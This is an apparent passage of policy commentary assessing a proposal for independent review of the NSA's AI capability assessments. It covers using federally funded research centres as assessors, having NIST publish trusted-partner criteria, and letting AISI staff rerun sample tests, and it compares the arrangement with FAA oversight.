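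As a remedy, the Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by MITRE, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. It accepts that the extra assessment would take time and money but considers this manageable.

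The FAA also does both jobs: it writes airworthiness rules and decides whether aircraft comply with them. This is acceptable because the public can comment on the rules, the applicant can see the result, and foreign regulators can check the same aircraft. The NSA's arrangement lacks most of those safeguards, so its secrecy is a bigger problem than the combination of jobs.

The research centres would help with technical mistakes. They would be less convincing as a check on the NSA, because its parent, the Defense Department, would appoint them and already pays for much of their work. Publishing the partner criteria is the better half of the proposal, since it needs no new assessor and would let a rejected hospital or utility find out why. To check the threshold itself, the NSA could let AISI's cleared staff rerun a sample of its tests, since AISI works for a different government.
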